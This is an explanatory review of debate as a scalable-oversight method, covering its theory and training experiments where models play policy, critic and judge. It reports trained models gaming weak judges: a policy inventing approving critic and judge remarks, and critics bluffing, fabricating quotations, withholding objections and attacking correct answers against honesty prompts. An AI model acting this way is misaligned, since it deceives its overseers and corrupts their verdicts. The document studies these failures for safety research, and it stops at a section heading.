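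Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a real debate, because the honest side could explain why failing to find a factor proves so little. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every question they had been studying. The debater chooses a relevant subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, ten of them will all be true only about once in 1,000 attempts. The argument therefore almost certainly contains a false premise, but even the debater that built it doesn't know which premise is false.

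Honest arguments can look just as fragile. Two correct arguments were each about 30 steps long with less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

They give worked examples instead of a success rate, so it is unclear how often a trained model would find such arguments. But the examples do undermine the idea that if a critic knows an answer is wrong, it can show why. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could have verified with that power, which falls well short of PSPACE. A judge can still trust an argument that is small enough to search for flaws, or one so robust that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong.

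### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making the policy write out its full reasoning in steps that a person could check. The critic flags a step as wrong, and the judge consults human judgement about that step only. The paper proves that an honest debater can win this game in polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is. For example, a rater checking a contract drafted by a model would read the same number of sentences whether the contract was ten pages long or a thousand.

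The guarantee holds only if the policy can produce the complete argument. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a version people can follow may be far too long for a model to write, even when one that another model could check is short. Splitting up the argument during the debate would avoid most of that writing, but it makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

### Making the policy find the error

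*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but changes who has to locate the mistake. The policy, called the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The policy must then choose one of those probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

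In the RSA-2048 example, the critic could give each of the policy's two claims a 50% chance. The conclusion needs both to be true, so it no longer follows. To defend it, the policy would have to identify a probability that is too low, but it knows no more than the critic about where the factors are. The critic therefore wins when neither side can locate the flaw.

Under the protocol, an honest policy always wins if it can split its claim into subclaims that it can solve and if the resulting argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. An honest critic wins on average against a dishonest policy even if the argument is unstable, using about as much computation as the policy. Correct but unstable arguments therefore lose, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept for the sake of safety. The July 2026 version corrects an error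 in the main theorem caused by an earlier preprint's definition of stability.

The proof constructs the critic for one particular policy by repeatedly playing that policy against itself. Once the policy changes, the guarantee requires a new critic. This is a theoretical argument for an adaptive critic, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the critic the proof requires.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

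Li and colleagues replace this tailored critic with one that follows a fixed procedure. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a topic are sound and support it, and the policy reports that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 reports are false. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a false report. If the policy reports that only 50 do, a single false report could reverse the outcome, and the critic's chance may be as low as 2%. The rules let the critic reject an argument this sensitive, and the policy then loses.

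To apply the same test to any way of combining subclaims, the critic finds weights *tᵢ* ≥ 0 that solve

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } B$$

where *B* is any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion. The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. If it is within an agreed limit, the critic picks subclaim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/ρ. When the conclusion is false, the false subclaims form one of the sets *B*, so the critic hits one with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 papers, each of them gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

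After *d* rounds of splitting, a person checks the remaining subclaim. A false answer then loses with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, which is 1 in 64 if ρ is 4 and there are three rounds. About 190 such debates would catch a false answer with 95% probability. If every split has 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the lowest level would take 970,299 judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that their method is close to the best possible when people supply only verdicts. If every split has a sensitivity of 4, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgements in this example, even with an honest critic's help.

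Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average. The incentive to be honest in a single debate can still be very weak, because a dishonest policy could win 63 debates out of 64, while an honest one always wins. A developer would therefore have to run many debates per answer to make lying clearly worse than honesty.

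This critic doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, and it has nothing to learn. The theoretical case for an adaptive critic therefore depends on the protocol. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with no opponent, in which a verifier questions a single model. A correct verdict also doesn't determine what else a debate conveys, because a debater can often choose among several winning arguments (Holland, Zhu and Xue, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026).

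### Is the truth easier to defend?

Experiments can test whether language models find the truth easier to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, cite Khan and colleagues (2024), who found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges reach more accurate conclusions, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. This evidence is about correctness rather than honesty, because a debater assigned the wrong answer isn't lying if it believes that answer, as it may.

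Carro and colleagues first asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, what they believed about 300 moral and other subjective questions. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its position when the question was reworded. The models then debated one another, taking both sides, with a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

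Two other findings are less favourable to debate. When GPT-5 compared arguments that a model had written for and against its own belief, without knowing which was which, it rated those against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. A judge that rewards well-made arguments might therefore favour an insincere debater. The models also often changed sides when they learned that the judge's outlook conflicted with their belief, and rarely did so otherwise. OpenAI's game allows this kind of sycophancy towards the judge because debaters choose their own answers.

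The questions had no correct answers, so these results come closer to measuring honesty than most debate experiments do. But the models may have succeeded in arguing for their beliefs because the judge already agreed with them. When both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time, across different debaters. Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that the judge's own opinions mattered a great deal. Some questions, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe, were also easy, so the debaters and the judge may have shared the obvious view.

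When the debaters took turns, the judge also significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. A critic that always replies last could therefore win more often than the quality of its objections justifies.

### What training has to achieve

A theorem about ideal debaters is useful only if training produces debaters close to that ideal. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) based on debate. Any such argument has to explain why training would succeed, and OpenAI's original debate proposal describes several ways it might fail.

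Both debaters might become honest and then lose the ability to catch lies, because they have none left to practice on. One could then go back to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. The debaters also have to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using the same network for both sides keeps them equally strong, but may make them miss the same errors. Finally, the game has to stay zero-sum, or both could earn reward by agreeing on a consistent lie.

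The scoring can also encourage dishonesty. If only winning counts, a debater that expects to lose has an incentive to gamble on a misleading argument, much as a Go player who is behind starts a risky fight. OpenAI suggested that a graded score might discourage this, since gambles that usually backfire would lower the debater's average score. Developers can measure whether debates are converging by asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If every new statement still changes the judge's mind near the end, the debate isn't working.

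Proposals differ on whether to keep the critic after training. OpenAI thought the policy could then answer alone. In doubly-efficient debate, the critic stays, and users trust the policy's answer unless the critic objects.

Having humans judge every training debate would be too expensive, so OpenAI proposed training a model to predict their verdicts and using it to judge most debates. OpenAI argued that this model could be weaker than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. But this model is also a learned scorer, and if it stays frozen, the debaters can learn to exploit its errors. The proofs assume the judge's verdict on the final step is correct, so their guarantees don't cover systematic errors of this kind.

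## Training a critic to argue before a frozen judge

If refuting a lie is easier than telling one, a policy that trains against a critic should move towards correct answers even when a weak model decides who wins. Testing this requires training both sides, which is expensive, so most early experiments only prompted already trained models to debate. The few experiments that did train debaters have produced conflicting results on whether the critic keeps the judge from being fooled or learns to fool it.

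### Debaters with assigned sides

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Each gave two speeches, and both sides wrote at the same time, so a speech could reply only to the previous round. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. It stayed frozen during debate training, and each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in that debater's side.

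At each turn the experimenters sampled two speeches, continued the debate from both, and averaged the judge's final confidence over the branches. Training then made the better speech more likely. The trained model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge picked the correct answer 4 percentage points more often. A 2023 attempt had found no significant gain.

The same judge became no more accurate when a model trained to persuade it without an opponent, an arrangement called consultancy. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training. The trained consultant mostly repeated itself, and 98% of the quoted text in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Debaters' win rates under the training judge were closely correlated with their win rates under GPT-4o (0.98), but the correlation was much weaker for consultants (0.51), who had probably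 learned quirks of the training judge.

Refutation, the mechanism that debate theory relies on, seemed to contribute little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading speeches side by side from two consultants who had not seen each other's. The judge was also just as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply. Most of the benefit apparently came from seeing evidence for both answers.

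These results concern the judge's accuracy. The experimenters assigned the sides, so the debaters couldn't learn to choose better answers, and half of the training rewarded them for defending a wrong one. It was still unclear whether debate improves the answers a policy chooses itself.

### DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the policy choose its answer. They used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and kept half of them for validation. The policy was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves 66.7% of the validation problems alone. The policy began slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

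| Protocol | What determines the verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | the judge reads the policy's solution | *r* to the policy |
| Answer and critique | the judge reads the solution and the critic's objection | *r* to the policy, 1 − *r* to the critic |
| Answer, critique and rebuttal | the judge also reads the policy's reply | *r* to the policy for both turns, 1 − *r* to the critic |
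| RLVR | a program compares the final answer with the key | 1 or 0 to the policy |

As before, *r* is the share of the judge's eight votes that accept the answer. One network serves as both policy and critic, with a different prompt for each role. In each role, it reasons privately before it writes, and the judge and the other role see only the visible text.

For each training example, the network plays the debate once up to a randomly chosen turn, then writes several alternatives for that turn, each leading to its own verdict. When the turn is the critic's, the network writes several critiques of one solution, and training favours those that turned the most votes against the solution. Only the RLVR run uses the answer key, to estimate what training against a perfect judge could achieve.

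| Training | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Answer and critique | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

The critic therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the answer-only runs and RLVR:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

This percentage is fragile because both differences are small. If debate had peaked at the lower end of its interval, it would have been 23%. The RLVR figure also comes from a single run. The calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

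Without a critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy peaked, while accuracy and the judge's MCC fell, which is the clearest sign of reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the MCC held up for much longer. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so staying near the peak matters more than gaining an extra two points there.

However, the comparison is confounded because the debate runs used a quarter of the answer-only runs' learning rate, and only half of each debate batch trained the policy's solutions. Slower training alone could delay reward hacking. The three answer-only runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't test this possibility.

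Some evidence suggests slow training isn't the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues matched policies against critics from nearby points in training. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of the steps and the policy for the first 40%, after which neither made consistent progress. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time and didn't collapse afterwards. They also found no sign of the cycles OpenAI had feared, in which honest debaters lose the ability to catch lies.

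### How the policy fooled the judge

When trained without a critic, the policy learned to write the verdict that the judge was supposed to give. In one problem, a secretary receives nine letters during the day, numbered 1 to 9 in order of arrival. Each new letter goes on top of the pile, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, the secretary has already typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters.

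The policy reasoned that any subset of letters 1 to 7 could still be in the pile and that letter 9 would always come first in the afternoon, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. With *k* of the first seven letters left, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, so the correct total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704$$

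After its solution, the policy added invented remarks from a critic and the judge. The invented critic could find no flaws, and the invented judge found the argument easy to follow. This run had no critic, and the real judge had not yet read the answer. The real judge then repeated the policy's reasoning and accepted 128.

Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The policy also wrote with more authority, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial.

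A trick like this spreads easily because it works on every problem, whereas a method for counting letters helps with only a few. The experiment gives some support for this explanation, since rewards on training problems and new problems stayed much closer together with the judge than with RLVR. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the gap widened far more for RLVR than for the answer-only runs. Learning to persuade the judge evidently transfers to new problems more readily than learning mathematics does, so even a few exploitable problems could affect a policy's behaviour on every problem.

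### What the critic learned

The policy trained with a critic didn't show the same hacking late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Its critic became good at pointing out skipped steps and unsupported claims.

For example, one problem asks for the smallest value of a product of two sums. The policy derived a lower limit for one of the sums, assumed the sum could reach it, and answered about 15.86. The critic, which was limited to 100 words, objected that no positive numbers make the sum equal that limit. The judge checked the algebra, agreed and rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the policy's answer was close enough to look plausible.

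The critic also learned to quibble, such as over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority. In another debate, the critic objected that the policy's correct solution to a geometric sequence problem was contradictory, but the judge checked the steps and rejected the objection.

Meanwhile, the critic went from often confirming that solutions were correct early in training to rarely doing so by the end. This happened even though it was prompted to act as an "Honest Broker" whose main duty was to the truth, and to confirm any solution in which it found no material flaw. A critic prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution learned the same behaviour.

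The study's most direct evidence about honesty is unfavourable. Training taught a model to dispute answers that it may well have believed, against explicit instructions. The same network writes the answers, so the final policy was also trained to do this. The experiment did not measure what the model believed, and its accuracy and MCC results measure correctness rather than honesty.

### Weaker judges

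Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer solve many of the problems and had to depend more on what the debaters wrote.

The answer-only policy hacked the weakened judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic made the judge's MCC more stable and the policy more accurate, and adding a rebuttal improved both further. With a rebuttal, the policy trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge without a rebuttal. The rebuttal had shown no advantage in preliminary runs with the normal judge, where there was less hacking to counter.

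The critic began to invent quotations from the solution, claim that the policy had misread the question, and use bold type and capital letters for emphasis. These tactics easily swayed the judge when there was no rebuttal. When the policy could reply, it used the same style and added accusations against the critic, but the judge focused more on the mathematics and its verdicts improved. Neither debater had become more truthful, so an increase in the judge's accuracy isn't evidence that the debaters are more honest.

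### Players told to mislead

In another test, the policy's prompt asked for a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first the policy complied, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." The policy's accuracy started much lower than usual but rose to a similar peak during training, because the policy learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problem.

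Accuracy also recovered without a critic, so debate wasn't necessary to override the instruction. Debate again raised peak accuracy and made the judge harder to exploit. With the weakened judge and no critic, the policy took about 20% of its training to learn to disregard the prompt, then began to hack the judge.

Instructing the critic to mislead had a more persistent effect. In runs with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. The critic still fabricated arithmetic errors and bluffed after training, which lowered the judge's MCC, but the policy's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

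The different outcomes make sense given the rewards. Solving the problem is often the easiest way for the policy to win votes, so its reward discourages it from following an instruction to be wrong. An instruction to attack correct solutions is consistent with the critic's reward. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild, because a prompt is easier to override than a tendency to deceive learned in earlier training.

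### When the judge rejects correct answers

In another experiment from 2026, the judge did worse by the end. The experiment used the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition math questions. Qwen3-30B served as both policy and critic, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The debates had either two turns, a solution and a critique, or four, with an added reply from the policy and a second response from the critic.

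With the Llama judge, the policies trained by debate became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained with RLVR. The judge's verdicts became less accurate during training. In the four-turn debates, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

Transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete or insufficient whether or not anything was missing. In the four-turn debates, the critic often began by saying that the solution appeared correct, which left the policy with no objection to answer. It then used the final turn to call the solution wrong.

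When a copy of Qwen3-30B served as judge, the same behaviour developed more slowly and did less harm. But that judge separated correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly from the start, so all the training methods gave similar accuracy and the runs couldn't show whether the critic helped.

A policy can improve while its judge gets worse, as long as the judge still accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Answering correctly then raises the policy's expected reward by *a* − *b*. The MATH experiment scored each answer against the average for its group, so a critic that lowered *a* and *b* equally would leave this incentive intact.

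These made-up figures assume that 80% of answers are correct.

| | Before the critic learns to bluff | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (*a*) | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | 40% | 5% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 84% | 51% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Policy's gain from being right (*a* − *b*) | 0.50 | 0.35 |

After the change, the judge does little better than chance, but the policy still has 70% of its original incentive to answer correctly. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject every answer, *a* and *b* would both be zero and the policy would learn nothing. A falling MCC is therefore a warning about the reward, even while the policy's accuracy is still rising.

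The experimenters reported only one random seed for these runs and had put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the run without a critic. They presented the results as early signs. They measured whether answers were correct because honesty was harder to define.

### Why bluffing pays

Both experiments reward the critic only when the judge rejects the answer. Under DeepMind's rule, if the critic concedes that a solution is correct and all eight votes are to accept it, the critic gets a reward of 0. A false objection to the same solution would get 0.125 if it changed one vote and 0 if it changed none. Conceding therefore never gets a higher reward than raising a false objection, however rarely such objections succeed.

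The theory of debate assumes that the judge's final verdict is reliable. When the judge is fallible, the critic learns from every mistaken rejection which kind of bluff to try again, which is why telling it to be honest had no lasting effect.

Speaking last gives the critic another advantage, because the policy can't correct a false objection raised in the final turn. Carro and colleagues had found that a judge tended to favour the second speaker in debates between untrained models. But DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the two-turn debates, and the judge in those debates remained reliable, so speaking last can't be enough to make a judge unreliable.

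### Limiting the critic

DeepMind's main defence against the judge's preference for longer text was a word limit on the critic. In preliminary runs without a limit, this preference led the critic to write much longer objections and soon win on almost every problem. In the main runs, DeepMind asked the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. Training was similar at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic grew more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate without lowering the policy's accuracy.

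The 150-word limit is too short to explain some real errors. A critic that finds a subtle mistake in a long proof may have room to name it but not to show a weaker judge why it matters. The policy's solution has no word limit. Kenton and colleagues nevertheless think that players in debate training will by default learn to hack the judge unless something restricts them, and they consider finding less restrictive ways to balance the game an important problem for future work.

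A rebuttal lets the policy expose a bluff, and if the debate ends there, it also denies the critic the last word. In one of DeepMind's debates, the critic had found no error and only urged the weakened judge to check a correct calculation closely. The policy replied by explaining why the calculation was standard, and the judge accepted the answer. Rebuttals helped less in the MATH experiment's four-turn debates, because the critic could save its attack until after the rebuttal.

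Other evidence on rebuttals is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed rebuttals from debates between untrained models and found no measurable change in the judge's verdicts. The critics were free to agree with a solution and had not been trained to defeat one, so there may have been fewer bluffs to answer. Rebuttals may become more useful as training makes critics less honest.

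The MATH experimenters suggested having both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that neither could reply to the other's last words. This wouldn't fully prevent the ambush they had observed, because a critic could still save its attack for its final statement, and the policy would have to write its own without seeing that attack. The rules would also have to forbid new objections at that stage.

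They also suggested a large penalty for an objection that the policy can show to be spurious. If a false objection gains the critic 0.25 on average and the policy exposes it half the time, a penalty above 0.5 would make conceding the better choice. But if the same weak judge decides whether the policy has exposed an objection, a persuasive policy could get valid objections penalised too, and the critic might learn to keep quiet about errors that are hard to demonstrate. The experimenters had not yet tested either proposal and were unsure whether such fixes would produce a sound protocol or just move the problem elsewhere.

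DeepMind tried some simpler changes that didn't work. In preliminary runs, allowing draws did no better than training without a critic, and neither did freezing the critic. Having the judge choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge chose for reasons other than correctness. Requiring the policy to write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and performance then declined rapidly.

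### Paying the critic for the truth

A more direct remedy is to reward the critic when the judge correctly accepts or rejects the answer. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a frozen policy and the answer key. They trained a second critic without a judge, basing its reward only on whether its own assessment was correct.

The second critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but the critic that had to convince the judge improved only slowly. The model could therefore recognise many of the errors but had difficulty convincing the judge of them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its initial judgement, or its votes too noisy to learn from, but didn't investigate which.

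This is discouraging for debate in general. A truthful critic has to correct the judge's mistakes in both directions, while an ordinary critic can earn its reward by exploiting them. The remedy also needs problems with known answers, and a developer who has those could use RLVR instead. It might still be useful if a critic trained on them stayed truthful on other problems, which the experiment didn't test.

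### Why the results differ

| | DeepMind | MATH experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and critic | comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems at the start of training | the policy failed about a third | the policy could already solve most |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, roughly 575 words |
| Judge's verdicts | stayed fairly reliable | increasingly rejected correct answers |
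| Policy's accuracy | rose, then held | rose |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise how hard the problems were. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of MATH and judge solutions to it well, and they think this is why the other team handicapped the policy by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' own policy had room to improve as both a solver and a critic.

Task difficulty also affects how much reward a critic can get by pointing out real errors. At DeepMind's peak accuracy, about one answer in four was wrong, so the critic had many real errors to find. If a policy is right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 answers contain no error for the critic to point out, and it can increase its reward on those answers only by persuading the judge to reject a correct one.

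The other differences probably matter at least as much, because DeepMind saw both failures when it changed the conditions of its runs. Removing the word limit let the critic dominate, and weakening the judge led to fabricated quotations and successful bluffs. Both changes made DeepMind's set-up more like the MATH experiment without changing how hard the problems were. No experiment has varied all of these factors separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

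Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy in five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Debate made the judge's verdicts clearly more accurate in three pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. Where debate didn't help, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked much less of the work once it could report the critic's opinion.

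The Llama judge's behaviour fits the second part of this account, since it gave in to emphatic language that contained no checkable error. DeepMind's normal judge worked through the algebra even when the critic was emphatic. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are few. They also didn't train any of the models, so their condition may not hold once a critic starts learning to discourage the judge from checking.

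### Outside mathematics

The most serious limit on DeepMind's result is that every task was a mathematics problem with a definite answer, so a judge that doubts an objection can redo the calculation. It may have no comparable check for a question about values or a long report with no reference answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that in these cases persuasive or sycophantic arguments could be much harder to tell from sound ones.

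Kenton and colleagues are most interested in tasks that a program can't fully check. They give the example of a coding agent, which should write code that passes its tests and that people can maintain. A program can check the tests, but judging whether the code is maintainable takes an opinion, which a critic could exploit.

Mathematics also makes part of the judge's work harder. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the verdict depends only on the final answer, so finding a faulty step doesn't settle it. The judge may still have to solve the problem, which removes much of the advantage that debate should give a weaker judge. On a task where the reasoning counts, demonstrating a single error could be enough to decide the verdict.

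Kenton and colleagues don't know why the critic kept the judge's verdicts stable, or why accuracy levelled off below RLVR's. Their judge and policy also have similar architectures and training data. A person supervising a much more capable model would differ from it in more ways, and the model might find weaknesses in that person's judgement that don't exist in Flash Lite.

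## Whether the critic itself has to keep learning

DeepMind's main runs and the MATH experiment both trained the critic alongside the policy, so they can't show whether a frozen critic would have done as well. A frozen critic takes less compute and can't learn to bluff, but it stays the same while the policy learns which faults the critic tends to miss. The few experiments relevant to this choice have conflicting results. All of them measure correctness, or a judge's verdicts on it, and none examines what the policy believed.

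### Freezing a checked critic

*RLAC* compared a frozen critic with a trained one using the same validator, so any difference should come from the critic's learning. In the coding runs, the share of the frozen critic's test inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

Fewer errors in the policy's programs are unlikely to explain the falling share, because the trained critic tested the more accurate policy and still found errors more often. The frozen critic's tests had narrowed to small variations on earlier ones, and the policy passed them by writing simpler or shorter programs instead of fixing bugs.

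The benefit to the policy was small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the starting model passed 91.5%, the policy trained with the frozen critic passed 92.1%, and the policy trained with the adaptive critic passed 93.3%. The policy trained with the frozen critic solved one more problem than the starting model, and the one trained with the adaptive critic solved three more, a gap that could easily be luck.

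The biography runs used Qwen3-4B and eight-sentence texts.

| Critic | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The policy trained against the frozen critic had slightly higher precision, by 0.008. The experimenters call this gain superficial because the policy achieved it by making fewer claims. It made 3.81 fewer correct claims and 1.07 fewer incorrect ones than the policy trained against the adaptive critic. Its biographies are therefore preferable only if a false claim does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a true claim does good.

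The critics' objections are clearer evidence that the policy had learned to evade the frozen critic. An objection succeeded if the disputed claim was false. The frozen critic's success rate quickly fell to about 19%, while the trained critic's fell more slowly, to about 40% by round 16. In the finished policies' test biographies, about 18% of claims were false in both cases. If the training biographies were similar, the frozen critic had become little better than picking claims at random, while the trained one found errors about twice as often as chance.

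Precision still held up, perhaps because the validator never rewards a false objection. If the policy learns to evade a critic whose objections are checked, the critic mostly stops providing a useful training signal, which is less harmful than providing a misleading one.

### Freezing a critic that argues before a judge

DeepMind's evidence is a single sentence in which Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary debates with frozen critics, accessed through an API, did no better than training without a critic, or did worse. They conclude that training the critic together with the policy is essential.

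The paper gives no figures and doesn't identify the critics. Its main runs used one network as both policy and critic, so switching to a critic behind an API stopped the critic from learning, brought in a different model, and meant the critic no longer gained from the policy's growing skill at mathematics. Any of these changes could have caused the poor result.

Another of their findings suggests that "essential" is too strong. The trained critic made no consistent progress after roughly the first quarter of training, yet the policy's accuracy held for long afterwards. Nobody has reported freezing the critic at that point. A frozen critic might have done just as well, or it might have failed if the original critic was still adjusting to each change in the policy without getting better overall.

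Experiments with frozen scorers don't settle whether the critic must keep learning either. *Critic* can also mean a network that estimates whether an answer will be correct, without arguing about it. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), a policy learning an arithmetic puzzle exploited every frozen critic of this kind within a few hundred updates, however good the critic was at the start. Only retraining the critic on the policy's outputs prevented this.

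*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found the opposite over 310 training steps. Its frozen critic ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about as well at the end as at the beginning, except in a run where the policy almost stopped finishing its answers. When the policy received the critic's exact score as its reward, it learned to exploit the score's length bias, and its early gains faded. Turning the score into a pass or fail kept the policy away from the answers that the critic misjudged.

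### Selecting critiques instead of training a critic

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Dewi Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from strengthening the critic. They imitated training by selecting from a large pool of samples.

For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge read each solution with each of its critiques, and the judge's probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" became the solution's score with that critique. To imitate a trained critic, the procedure draws *m* critiques of a solution and keeps the one that gives the solution the lowest score. The solution's value is the average of this lowest score over all such draws. To imitate a trained policy, the procedure draws *n* solutions and keeps the one with the highest value. Setting *m* to 1 gives a frozen critic.

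The experimenters could calculate these averages exactly from the pool. If a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom among *N*, best-of-*n* selects it with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the top solution's chance of selection rises from 2% to 18%.

These made-up scores show why a stronger critic could matter.

| Solution | Scores after three critiques | Average (frozen critic) | Lowest (strongest critique) |
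|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but polished | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Correct but plain | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The frozen critic gives the wrong solution a higher score than the correct one, because only one critique in three exposes the wrong solution's error. Selecting the strongest critique ranks the correct solution first. But if one critique of the correct solution had been a bluff that cut its score to 0.2, selecting the strongest critique would also have ranked the wrong solution first.

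The main runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the solutions and critiques and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (formal mathematical proofs). Sonnet solved each question in 5% to 60% of attempts, which left room for improvement.

Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the programs less accurate but raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. Adding an unoptimised critic reduced judge hacking on the programs and proofs, lowering the judge's approval and raising accuracy. Selecting the strongest of ten critiques made almost no further difference in any of the three domains. The same pattern appeared with other debaters and judges, and in a repeat with 30 randomly chosen questions.

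Adding a rebuttal round improved accuracy on programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where letting the policy think for longer worked better than debate. With rebuttals, optimising the critic seemed to help slightly on programming questions, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether it did.

#### What a stronger critique contains

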